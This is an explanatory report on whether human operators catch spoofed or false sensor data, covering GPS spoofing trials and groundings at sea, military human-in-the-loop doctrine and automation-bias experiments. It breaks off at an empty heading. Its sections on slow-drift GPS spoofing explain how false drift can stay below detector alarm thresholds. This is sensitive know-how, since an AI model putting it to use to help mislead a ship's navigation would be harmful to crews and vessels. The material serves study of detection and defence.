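# Whether human operators catch spoofed or manipulated sensor data

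## What it means for an operator to catch false sensor data

Modern ships, aircraft and weapons rely on sensor data. A satellite navigation receiver computes a position, a radar tracks an approaching aircraft, or a camera identifies a vehicle, and a crew or computer acts on the result. An adversary who corrupts this data can send a ship onto rocks or a missile into the wrong building without attacking either one directly. Designers try to make the equipment harder to fool, but militaries and safety regulators also count on a human operator to notice that something is wrong and step in. This report examines whether having a person between the sensor and the action protects the weapon or vehicle against deception.

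Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, called the person who must authorise each attack a "natural fail-safe". The argument rests on common sense. A machine does what its program dictates, whereas a person who is given the coordinates of their own base as a target can dismiss them as an error. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015) proposed "human firewalls" against "hacking and spoofing attacks". The philosopher David Danks, writing in IEEE Spectrum about images that an attacker has altered to fool a computer, advised readers to "Keep humans in (or on) the loop" so that people would recognise the attack and correct the system, but qualified this with "hopefully!"

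The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs weapons able to act on their own, never states that operators will catch spoofing, but two of its definitions together imply it. The directive counts jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of weapon "failure", and it defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an attack after a failure, before the damage becomes unacceptable. It also requires weapons that use AI to withstand spoofing and requires the services to train operators in what an adversary might do. In 2026 a Pentagon official cited the directive to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* and said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", a stronger claim than the directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive may change, since a presidential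 memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, wrote about military AI in general rather than spoofing, and said that treating the human in the loop as protection "engenders a false sense of security". CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses military operations, reached a similar view from combat records. It found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case from 2011, soldiers whose post had been attacked every day for a week mistook a group of girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men and killed one of them. Enemy deception played no part. The CNA figure is a share of casualties, not an error rate per decision, but it shows that people make grave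 mistakes with data that nobody has falsified.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) concluded that a human in the loop "cannot prevent all accidents or errors", yet they still wanted well-designed human safeguards alongside technical ones. Scharre conceded that people were in the loop when US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, but argued that the crews could then stop the system from doing it again. That is a weaker claim than most readers will take from the word "fail-safe". A person who halts a weapon after the first wrong shot has limited the damage. Whether a person prevents the first error is a separate and harder question, and it is the one that matters for a ship about to run aground or an airliner on an air defence radar.

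### Spoofing, jamming and the loop

Spoofing means sending a sensor or receiver false signals that it processes as real. For example, a transmitter can imitate the signals of navigation satellites so that a ship's receiver computes a position a mile from where the ship is, while the display looks normal. Jamming overwhelms the signal with noise so that the receiver loses it. If this happens in a delivery van, the map stops updating and shows a warning that it has no signal, so the driver knows at once that the map is useless. Jamming therefore seldom misleads anyone for long.

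GPS is the American version of the satellite navigation systems known collectively as GNSS. Someone who spoofs GNSS can make the reported position jump, which a watchful navigator may notice, or can use slow drift, moving the reported position away from the true one gradually enough to look like normal error. With a decoy such as an inflatable tank, the camera accurately records a fake object, and the decoy sends no false radio signal.

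A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person approves, as when a drone crew must confirm a target before firing a missile. A human is on the loop when the system acts unless a supervisor stops it, as when a warship's defences automatically fire at incoming missiles while an officer watches and can stop the firing. Defense One gave Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis system as examples of weapons with such a supervised mode. The boundary can depend more on rules than on hardware. Just Security noted in 2026 that some weapons able to operate fully on their own count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone".

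If the operator hesitates, a weapon with a human in the loop holds its fire, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead and attacks. Neither arrangement helps if the operator believes the false data, because even an operator in the loop will then approve the attack. Navigation by autopilot resembles the second arrangement, since the ship keeps steering by a false position until somebody on the bridge intervenes.

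### Noticing, distrusting, recognising

"Detecting" a deception can mean noticing an anomaly, ceasing to rely on the source, or recognising an adversary, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish these. A ship's officer who sees that the water under the keel is shallower than it should be at the position on the screen has noticed an anomaly. If the officer then sets the GPS position aside and fixes the ship's position by radar and landmarks, the officer has stopped relying on the source. The officer has recognised an adversary only if the officer also concludes that somebody is transmitting false signals.

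In this report, catching false sensor data means ceasing to rely on them in time to avoid harm, whether or not the operator knows that an adversary caused them. False data do harm only through the decisions that people or machines base on them. A ship's officer who wrongly blames a broken antenna for a false position and navigates by the coastline is as safe as one who correctly suspects an attack and does the same, but suspecting an attack does not protect an officer who keeps steering by the false position.

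Recognizing spoofing still lets a crew warn others and suspect every receiver that uses the same signal. It can also keep the crew from trusting the false source again, as someone who blames a glitch may do after restarting the receiver and seeing a steady position return.

Scharre recounted two cases that fit this definition of a catch, although neither involved deception by an enemy. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds, but Petrov did not need to work out the cause to recognize the error. In April 1999, two American F-15E jets targeted a mobile radar in Serbia. The crew launched a weapon at coordinates from headquarters, and a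 crew member steered it by remote control using an infrared camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the crew member steered the weapon into an empty field.

Both stories support the claim that people can save a situation that a machine would have made worse. They are weaker evidence about spoofing, because an adversary staging a false attack would presumably choose a believable number of missiles, and the false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds involved no such choice. In the Serbian case, the crew had a camera that did not depend on the coordinates. The camera was an independent source, meaning one that the same false signal cannot corrupt. A view of the coast is an independent source when an adversary spoofs GPS. For a radar crew, a reply over IFF (identification friend or foe), the radio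 exchange by which aircraft show that they are friendly, is also an independent source, provided that the equipment works and nobody has tampered with it too.

### The chain from clue to action

A catch requires several things to go right in order. The false data must leave some clue that the operator could perceive. The operator must notice it. Having noticed, the operator must distrust the source enough to stop using it, and must then do the right thing before the harm occurs. The chance of a catch is the product of the chances at each step:

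P(catch) = P(a clue exists) × P(noticed, given a clue) × P(source distrusted, given notice) × P(right action in time, given distrust)

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, calculated only over the cases that passed the earlier steps, so the formula does not assume that the steps are independent. It leaves out luck, such as a crew switching to another source for unrelated reasons.

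In an example with invented numbers, a clue exists in 80% of deceptions, operators notice 60% of the clues, half of those who notice distrust the source, and 80% of those act correctly in time. Then P(catch) = 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.19. Each step succeeds at least half the time, but the operator catches fewer than one deception in five. Even if every step succeeded 90% of the time, the operator would catch only about 66% of deceptions, and catching 95% would require a success rate of nearly 99% at each step.

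The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so the weakest step limits the catch rate. In the example, making operators perfect at noticing would raise the catch rate from 19% to 32%, while making them act on every anomaly they notice would raise it to 38%. The first factor, the chance that there is a clue, depends on the equipment and the attack rather than the operator. If there is no clue, the catch rate is zero however vigilant the operator is.

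Operators can use common sense to catch false data when they can see the original data. Danks noted in IEEE Spectrum that no person would mistake a turtle for a rifle, as an image-recognition program has done, because a person can see the turtle in the picture. A navigator has no such picture, only a position on a chart that the receiver has already computed from the false signal. A false position looks the same as a true one until something else contradicts it. Danks saw the same difficulty in military surveillance, where a program may filter data on the sensor itself and never keep the original image, which could have revealed the error. Even when the image is kept, he added, people may not have time to look at it.

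A delay in one of the later steps leaves less time for those that follow. An operator who takes four minutes to become suspicious has four fewer minutes to turn the ship. A clever attack can also weaken several steps at once. Slow drift, for example, makes the clue fainter, delays the operator in noticing it, and is easy to explain innocently even when someone does look.

Automation bias can interfere with the two middle steps. It is the tendency to accept what an automated aid reports instead of checking other information, and psychologists have studied it in experiments for decades. It leads to errors of omission and commission. An operator makes an omission error by missing a problem because the aid did not report it, as when an officer never looks at the depth sounder because the electronic chart has raised no alarm. A commission error is following the aid's wrong advice even though other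 information contradicts it, as when an officer sees the shallow reading but steers by the chart anyway. Spoofing makes both more likely because the equipment sounds no alarm and displays false data with its usual precision, which inspires confidence.

### Why distrusting everything does not work

An operator can err by accepting false data or by rejecting genuine data, so suspicion alone is not enough. When the data are false, judging them false is a hit and accepting them is a miss. When the data are genuine, operators trust them nearly all the time, and judging them false is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of deceptions that the operator identifies as false data, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine data that the operator rejects.

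An operator who distrusts every reading has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. Their judgement carries no information because it is the same for every reading. The harm this does depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases an operator sees that involve deception. If one reading in a thousand is false, this operator rejects 999 good readings to avoid one bad one.

Base rates in the field can be more lopsided than that. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official US review of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which counted nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days against 41,000 aircraft sorties. A crew that treated every contact as a missile would have caught all nine but fired on thousands of friendly flights. An operator looking for false data among true data faces the same kind of difficulty.

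Rejecting good data also does harm. A ship in fog is in more danger without satellite navigation than with it, and an air defence crew that disbelieves its radar will let a real missile through. The Department of Defense directive acknowledges this when it says that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets". An adversary who makes operators give up on a sound instrument gets the effect of jamming without having to jam. A high catch rate therefore means little to a commander unless the study also reports how often participants rejected genuine data.

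### The available evidence and its gaps

Evidence on how well operators catch false sensor data comes from laboratory experiments, simulated attacks and real incidents. In the laboratory, researchers plant a fault in a simulated task, so that an automated aid gives a wrong reading, and count how many participants notice. They know exactly what was false and when, and can compare participants under the same conditions. The main weakness is that no attacker controls the fault, so it does not adapt to what the operator checks and is not designed to look plausible.

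Simulated attacks give more direct evidence. Researchers imitate an adversary's signal or its effects on the instruments and watch how crews, often trained ones, respond. But people who know they are in a trial tend to look for something odd, and they may meet more attacks in an afternoon than a working crew meets in years. The results therefore probably overstate operators' performance, at least in noticing that something is wrong.

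Real incidents involve real stakes and unprepared people, but the recorded ones are not a representative sample. A deception is recorded when someone notices it or when it ends badly enough to be investigated. Otherwise it leaves almost no trace, and the crew may remember only a slightly irregular voyage.

The effect on the apparent catch rate can be large. Suppose crews catch 19 of 100 deceptions, the illustrative rate of 19%, and report every catch. Suppose also that nine of the 81 they miss cause accidents that investigators trace to false data, while the rest are blamed on bad luck or go unnoticed. The record would then contain 28 cases, 19 of them caught by operators. The catch rate calculated from that record would be about two in three, more than three times the true rate.

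The bias can also make operators look worse than they are, if crews deal with strange readings without reporting them while every shootdown leads to an inquiry. Petrov's decision became famous because it turned out well, and the Patriot shootdowns became famous because people died. Such cases are good evidence of how operators catch or miss false data, and they often preserve details that no experiment could reproduce, but they cannot be used to estimate the rates in the formula. The attackers may know how many of their deceptions worked, but they have little reason to publish the figure.

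## Ship crews steering by false positions

An operator can catch false data only if it leaves some clue. The officer on watch on a ship's bridge has an electronic chart, one or two radars, a compass, a depth sounder, usually a spare GPS receiver, and the view from the windows. Several of these instruments take the ship's position from the same satellite signals, so one false signal can put the same wrong position on most of the screens at once. Whether the officer has a clue then depends on which sources do not use GPS, and on how large the error must grow before it shows up in them.

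### How one false position spreads

Bhatti and Humphreys, two engineers at the University of Texas at Austin, traced where a position goes after the receiver has computed it in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*. The electronic chart draws the ship's symbol at that position. The Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio broadcast by which ships report their position, course and speed to each other, sends it to everyone nearby. A spare GPS receiver picks up the same false signal, so it agrees with the first. The equipment appears to work normally, as the engineer Kassas pointed out in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*.

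A false GPS position can cause an autopilot to steer the ship off its route. A basic autopilot only holds a compass heading, but many ships add a track-keeping system that compares the GPS position with the planned route and adjusts the heading to close any gap. If a false signal moves the reported position 50 metres to the left of the route, the system steers right until the reported position is back on the line. The ship is then 50 metres to the right of the route, but the chart shows it exactly on course. An officer who steers by hand while watching the chart makes the same correction, and Bhatti and Humphreys used the same equations for both.

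Agreement between displays is weak evidence that any of them is right. An officer who compares the chart with the AIS position and the spare receiver is comparing positions that all come from GPS.

### What stays independent

The bridge crew also has sources of information that do not depend on the receiver. The table lists the main ones and their weaknesses, largely as Bhatti and Humphreys described them.

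| Source | What it gives | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Radar ranges to coast and buoys | The ship's position relative to land | Reaches about 20 km at best; echoes often match the chart poorly even when GPS is right |
| Visual bearings | A position from landmarks, or from the sun and stars | Needs clear weather and somebody to take the bearing |
| Depth sounder | The water under the keel | Reveals an error only where the true depth differs from the charted one; cannot look ahead |
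| Dead reckoning | A position worked out from heading, speed and time since the last fix | Currents and wind push the ship off the estimate |

The AIS positions of other ships do not belong on the list, because those ships also get them from GPS. Radar measures distances without GPS, but many sets can use GPS to hold the picture still as the ship moves. If a set is doing this during spoofing, the echo of the coastline slides across the screen when it should stay still. That is a good clue for a crew that knows what it means, but Bhatti and Humphreys feared that it might confuse a crew that had never thought about deception. They also noted that many crews do not overlay the radar picture on the chart, or would not trust the comparison if it disagreed with GPS.

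Far from land, radar has nothing to measure, and the seabed may be too deep or too flat to help. The officer can check the GPS position only against dead reckoning and perhaps the stars. Some electronic charts do the dead reckoning automatically and raise an alarm when the result differs from the GPS position by more than a set distance. The usefulness of this check depends on how small a false drift it can distinguish from the ship's normal drift at sea.

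### The White Rose of Drachs

In June 2013, Bhatti and Humphreys set up a spoofer on the upper deck of the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, and sent false GPS signals to the antennas above the bridge. The captain and deck crew, who were helping with the experiment, steered along a series of straight legs at about 15 knots. They corrected the heading whenever the chart showed the yacht straying, aiming to stay within 200 metres of the line.

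The researchers first introduced a false sideways drift of half a metre per second, about a third of walking pace. Once this had taken the yacht 200 metres off its line, they raised the drift to two metres per second. They stopped adding drift at 700 metres, leaving the yacht running parallel to its planned route. At those rates, the first 200 metres take just under seven minutes and the next 500 a little over four. The captain's corrections kept the reported position inside the corridor throughout, while the yacht itself moved out of it.

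Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course* reported that the attack raised no alarm on the bridge. Humphreys told the magazine, "The ship actually turned and we could all feel it", although the chart showed a straight line. People expecting the turn could feel it, but it may be a weak clue to spoofing. At 15 knots, a sideways drift of half a metre per second requires a heading change of less than four degrees, and a ship that meets a cross-current has to make the same change. The trial showed that false signals can lead a crew to steer a ship off course, but because this crew knew about the spoofer, it left open whether an unsuspecting crew would have noticed.

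### Why slow drift hides

Navigators call the combined push of current and wind "set and drift", and they seldom measure it directly. They estimate it by comparing the dead-reckoned position with a fix, which usually comes from GPS. If GPS places the ship 100 metres east of the position calculated from heading and speed, the navigator will naturally conclude that a current is running east. If a spoofer shifts the reported position slowly enough, the crew can therefore mistake the false offset for the effect of current or wind.

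Bhatti and Humphreys built a detector to find out how much a careful dead-reckoning check could achieve. At regular intervals, their software predicts the ship's position from compass, speed and its estimate of the current, then compares the prediction with GPS. In simplified form, it computes

q = (d / s)²

where d is the distance between the two positions and s is the standard deviation of the error that currents, wind and ordinary GPS noise would cause in each direction. A large q means that the gap is hard to explain innocently. The alarm sounds when q exceeds a threshold, which the designers choose so that

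P(q exceeds the threshold when nothing is wrong) = T / M

where T is the time between checks and M is the average time between false alarms. In their main example, Bhatti and Humphreys allowed one false alarm a month.

The yacht's alarm settings show why a slow drift can go undetected. The best interval between checks was about 250 seconds. To limit false alarms to one a month, the chance of one at each check must be about one in 10,000, so the alarm has to ignore any gap between the predicted and reported positions smaller than about 4.3 standard deviations. In the model of the sea, one standard deviation over 250 seconds is a little under 40 metres, which puts the alarm threshold at roughly 160 metres. A false drift of half a metre per second adds only 125 metres in that time and will usually pass, while a drift of two metres per second adds 500 metres and is easily detected. The software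 also updates its estimate of the current after each check, which absorbs some of the false drift and makes the next gap smaller.

Checking more often does not solve the problem, because the attack stands out more after a longer wait. The false drift grows in proportion to time, whereas the random error from currents grows, over long periods, with the square root of time. But if the crew waits longer, the ship may reach the rocks before the next check. With a false drift of half a metre per second, the crew had time for two checks at most before the yacht was 200 metres off.

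The two engineers summed up this trade-off as the chance that an attack takes the ship past its safety limit before any alarm, averaged over all possible start times. For the yacht's 200-metre corridor, the chance was about 90% under the worst attack they considered. For a ship with three kilometres to spare and false drifts of between 0.1 and one metre per second, the best interval was about 100 minutes, and the chance of missing the worst attack was still 67%. This chance fell close to zero only with seven kilometres or more to spare.

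When the researchers later ran the yacht's recorded data through the detector, the results matched the theory. They tried five different starting times for the checks. The detector raised no alarms during the gentle stage, but in four of the five runs it raised one during the faster stage, before the yacht was 700 metres off course. The data came from a single voyage, and the researchers had to assume a constant speed because the yacht's speed sensor was broken. A ship with better knowledge of the local currents would do better than the model suggests.

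Bhatti and Humphreys doubted that any detector using the navigation sensors common on today's ships could reliably catch a subtle attack in time. Their doubt seems too strong for a ship close to shore, since they also wrote that making full use of radar to check position against coastlines and buoys would significantly improve detection. The figures apply best to a ship beyond radar range of land but near something it can hit, such as an offshore shoal.

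### The Royal Majesty

In 1995, the passenger ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal while its crew steered by a false position, though nobody had attacked the ship. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on June 9 with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver lost the satellites and switched to dead reckoning, as designed. From then on, it calculated the ship's position from the compass and speed sensor, without correcting for wind and current.

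The receiver gave a one-second warning chirp, like a wristwatch, and its small screen showed "DR" and "SOL" for the rest of the voyage. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had never connected the louder external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark.

The autopilot was supposed to sound an alarm if the GPS position differed from its own dead-reckoned position by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS had also switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed sensor. They agreed almost perfectly, so the alarm stayed silent while the error grew to many miles. The master also required officers to plot the position by hand on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plots matched the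 screen and could not reveal the error.

An east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship 17 nautical miles (about 31 kilometres) west of its route over about 33 and a half hours. The ship drifted at an average of roughly a quarter of a metre per second, half the rate of the gentle stage on the White Rose of Drachs.

In the open ocean, the officers had two main clues that their GPS position was wrong. One was the pair of abbreviations on the GPS screen, which they all understood but none remembered seeing. The other was Loran-C, an older navigation system that used radio stations on land. Its receiver showed the correct position when the ship ran aground, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found their positions about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because the true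 gap must have been well over ten miles by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The US Coast Guard shut down Loran-C in 2010, so a ship on the same route today would not have it.

As the ship neared land, the clues multiplied:

- **About 6:45 p.m.** The chief officer saw a radar echo where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, one marking a wreck about 15 miles from the right one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy.
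- **About 8:30 p.m.** Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, to the second officer, who had taken over the watch. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, and ships in the traffic lanes cannot normally see them. He acknowledged the reports and did nothing.
- **About 8:42 p.m.** A fishing boat radioed a cruise ship and gave the Royal Majesty's true position. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not answer, since the position was some 17 miles from where he believed he was.
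- **By 9:45 p.m.** The next buoy had failed to appear. The second officer told the master that he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that the radar might have missed the buoy.
- **Shortly after 10:10 p.m.** A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer again did nothing, and the ship struck at 10:25.

Officers normally set the depth sounder's alarm to go off when the water under the keel fell below three metres, but it was still on the harbour setting of zero. The NTSB estimated that with the usual setting, the alarm might have warned them up to 40 minutes before the grounding. The second officer had also reduced his radar's range to six miles, and would have seen Nantucket on the 12-mile setting.

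The first step of the chain worked, at least on the last evening, because several independent clues reached the bridge. The officers either interpreted each clue to match the position on the screen or ignored it. The NTSB linked this to research on complacency with reliable automation, since the ship's GPS had worked well for more than three years. The chief officer's mistake is the most instructive because he did look for independent confirmation. He looked for a buoy where he expected one based on the false position, and by bad luck he found one.

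The Royal Majesty's grounding involved no adversary, which limits what it can show about spoofing. The ship's GPS receiver displayed "DR" and "SOL", a clue that a spoofed receiver would not give. Afterwards, shipowners made spare GPS receivers standard, and equipment makers made the loss of satellites more obvious. Either change would have exposed the loose cable, but neither exposes a false signal that reaches both receivers and looks healthy. An attacker could also choose the direction of the error, which in this case depended on the wind. The grounding shows how a competent crew can miss a slow error of this size, but it gives little evidence of how often crews would.

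### When the position jumps

Most of the spoofing that ships have reported was much easier to notice than this. In June 2017, GPS placed ships off Russia's Black Sea coast at an airport on land, an error that an officer could recognize without a detector by seeing water on all sides. In 2019, according to *A Structured Analysis of Information Security Incidents in the Maritime Sector* (2021), AIS displays at Shanghai showed ships gathering in large circles.

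The best measurements of spoofing at sea also mostly capture sudden jumps. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) searched the AIS broadcasts of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. Their software flagged a vessel when its reported position strayed more than five kilometres from its predicted path, or when it appeared to exceed 60 knots or be on land. They found 31 places where many vessels were flagged at once, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing.

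The five-kilometre threshold was sensible, because ordinary errors can reach hundreds of metres and a lower limit would have produced many false alarms. But the method misses slow drift, and would not have flagged the 700-metre deviation in the White Rose of Drachs experiment. The survey shows that conspicuous spoofing is common, but it does not establish how common subtle spoofing is.

Jumps in a ship's reported position may still do harm even when they are easy to notice. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025, and salvage took more than five weeks. According to a Georgia Tech article (2026) by Anna Raymaker, who also led the AIS study, the ship's reported position had jumped hundreds of miles south and begun moving in a new direction, which disoriented the crew before the ship eventually ran aground.

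It is well established that the ship grounded and that its tracking record contains a jump no ship could make. Raymaker and her colleagues also found the same spoofing pattern at the same location in January 2025, five months earlier, so the interference was not limited to that day. What the crew noticed, believed and did is not established. The article cites no official investigation or testimony from the bridge, and a tracking record contains only what the ship broadcast. It cannot show whether an officer switched to radar, whether the autopilot was following the false position, or how long anybody had to react. The claim that the jump confused the navigators is a plausible inference from the track and the outcome.

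Even if the crew did notice, that might not have been enough. An officer who rejects a false position still has to find the true one by radar or by eye, in waters where the chart has just stopped being useful, while a large ship keeps moving and takes a long time to turn. The equipment can make this harder. One officer told the Georgia Tech researchers that after spoofing he could not enter a position by hand on his ship's electronic chart, which showed him near Sicily when he was near Cyprus. If something similar happened on MSC Antonia, the crew passed the first two steps of the chain and perhaps the third, and failed at the last. They may instead have noticed late, or tried to make sense of the new position before abandoning it. The public evidence does not distinguish between these accounts.

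### Interference in the Gulf

Far more cases come from the Gulf in 2026, though most involve jamming. The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) reported evidence given to a UK parliamentary hearing that 970 ships a day lost GPS to jamming in the Strait of Hormuz in June. Windward, a maritime intelligence company, counted an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day worldwide between July and September, affecting 124,235 vessels, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*.

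Accidents are rare by comparison. Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* reported that Ramsey Faragher, who directs the Royal Institute of Navigation, a British professional body, attributed two groundings and one collision in 2025 to satellite interference. Crews probably do cope with jamming nearly all the time, since it is easy to notice, but comparing three accidents with more than 100,000 affected ships does not show how often they catch spoofing. The counts cover different years and mix ships in open water with ships in narrow channels, and the accident figure includes only those that somebody traced to interference.

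Faragher also explained why spoofing in such regions tends to leave a clue. Strong jamming first drowns out the real satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position. The receiver then searches for anything that resembles a satellite signal and locks on to the louder false one. An officer who was watching would see GPS fail and come back. The failure is a warning, but the officer may dismiss it once the position is steady again, because GPS appears to have recovered. That mistake is less likely if the officer has already switched to radar and landmarks instead of waiting for GPS to return.

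Faragher passed on speculation that Iran may at times have used subtler spoofing in the Gulf, to make crews believe they were outside Iranian waters when they had entered them. The false position would have to be believable, as it must be in a slow-drift attack. Such spoofing remains unconfirmed, and neither of the two tanker incidents the magazine described comes with evidence of it.

### What mariners report

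Interviews can show how these events appear to crews on the bridge, which tracking data cannot. For *A Sea of Cyber Threats*, Raymaker, Pickren and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 ship's officers from civilian and military vessels. Ten had experienced interference with navigation equipment. Four of them described GPS spoofing, three GPS jamming and three false AIS signals, with some overlap. Two reported "unknown interference", meaning they suspected an attack but could not confirm it.

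One captain who had seen false AIS contacts near Taiwan said that crews rely on AIS for so long that it becomes "a source of truth". His own crew had to make a concerted effort to convince themselves that the contacts were not real, he said. His account suggests that looking out of the window does not always settle the matter, because a crew can notice the problem and still find it hard to stop believing the screen.

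Experiencing an attack seemed to lower officers' confidence. Eight of the ten who had been through one doubted their ability to handle one, while only two of the 11 who felt confident or unconcerned had faced one. Raymaker and colleagues attributed part of this confidence to misconceptions about how well ships' systems resist attack. Fourteen of the 21 officers said their ship had no plan for responding to a cyberattack, and many had been told only to call the IT department.

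These are small numbers from volunteers, many of whom the researchers found through personal contacts and an online forum for mariners. The larger problem is that officers can only describe the deceptions they noticed. The same limit applies to the anonymous survey of satellite interference that the Royal Institute of Navigation (2025) opened that October. The survey also allowed people to respond more than once and asked those who operate several types of vessel to answer for the type with the worst problems, so it is useful for collecting problems but poorly suited to estimating how common they are.

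Naval crews have better equipment, including encrypted GPS signals that are much harder to imitate and inertial systems that track the ship's motion without any outside signal. But an operator must still recognise the anomaly and switch to another system, as Von Brock, Raymaker and colleagues noted in *Batten the Hatches* (2026). They interviewed 20 people who had served or worked on US Coast Guard and Navy vessels, and asked each what they would do in three imagined emergencies, one of which was GPS spoofing in clear weather. Such answers show what people know they should do, but are poor evidence of what they would notice at night, weeks into a voyage. Von Brock and colleagues themselves warned that the answers might not match behaviour at sea.

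Interviewees tended to treat a cyber problem like any other accident or breakdown on board. They looked at its effect on the ship and relied on practised seamanship, and at first gave little thought to who or what had caused it. This is often the right response to a false position, because a crew can catch the deception without knowing its cause. Von Brock and colleagues found that the habit makes ships resilient but can delay crews in discovering and containing an attack.

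## Why people overlook errors in automated displays

The officers of the Royal Majesty had evidence in front of them that their position was wrong but carried on. Psychologists have reproduced this kind of failure since the 1990s, mostly with students at simulated control panels. Their experiments are the best evidence on the second step of the chain, whether an operator notices an available clue.

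Some of this research covers people who supervise an automatic process and focuses on complacency, meaning that they monitor and check the process less than they should. The rest covers people who receive advice from a machine and focuses on automation bias. An omission error looks like plain complacency, since the operator was not watching when the aid gave no warning. A commission error seems to need another explanation, because it suggests that the operator weighed the advice against the correct information and trusted the machine too much.

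Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that complacency and most automation bias both result from how people direct their attention. When an aid has been reliable, people shift their attention to other work and don't properly take in information that contradicts the aid. On this account, most commission errors involve little weighing of evidence. This matters for spoofing because an officer who never takes in the depth sounder's reading, rather than giving it too little credit, has no reason to become suspicious.

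### Missing what the aid did not report

An omission error could be a lapse that would have happened without any automation. *Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Skitka, describes an experiment that separates such lapses from errors caused by automation. Eighty students flew a simplified aircraft simulation. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention, while watching a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, they had ten seconds to press the right button. Half the students also had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the monitor could miss events or give wrong instructions, and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

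The monitor failed to report six of the 100 events. Students who had the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). (The report's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, which does not match its averages.) The events were therefore easy to see for anyone who was looking, and having the monitor made students less likely to look.

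Students who used the monitor still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An organisation that judged the monitor by total score would keep it, and might never learn that its operators now missed 13 times as many of the events that the monitor failed to report, a category that includes spoofing.

The monitor also gave six wrong instructions, each contradicted by a gauge or the map. On average the students followed 3.92, or 65%. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The students guessed that the monitor reported 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in it does not explain why they followed its wrong instructions. Those who felt it allowed them to off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

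These participants were undergraduates earning course credit, but pilots have shown the same kind of pattern. In a 2001 simulator study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, some pilots had an aid that indicated where ice was forming on the aircraft. They made more correct decisions than pilots without the aid when it was right, but fewer when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they tended to follow it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

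### A second pair of eyes

Ships' bridges, cockpits and air defence posts usually have more than one person on duty. Skitka tested whether two people catch more than one person does, with 144 students on the same simulated flying task, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other was to help watch for events while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

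Across all conditions, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unreported events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54%). Pairs did not differ significantly from individuals on either measure.

This is surprising because, if each person misses 31% of events and the two watch independently, both will miss the same event only about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31). Pairs should then have missed about 0.6 of the six events, compared with nearly two for individuals. A gap of that size would very probably have shown up among 96 crews, so the two students were not watching independently. Both could rely on the same monitor, and each could also rely on a partner. Psychologists call the second effect social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group. In an earlier experiment that Skitka cited, groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes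 on a screen as people working alone.

This result may not carry over fully to real flight decks, because the co-pilots had sums to do, the students had no training as a crew, and real flight decks have procedures that assign each check to a named person. A companion study at NASA found that professional pilots working in pairs made these errors too, but it had no solo pilots for comparison, so it cannot show how much the second pilot helped. Still, the finding rules out the simple assumption that adding a person multiplies the chance of catching an error. A second officer helps most when looking at something the first is not.

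### Looking without seeing

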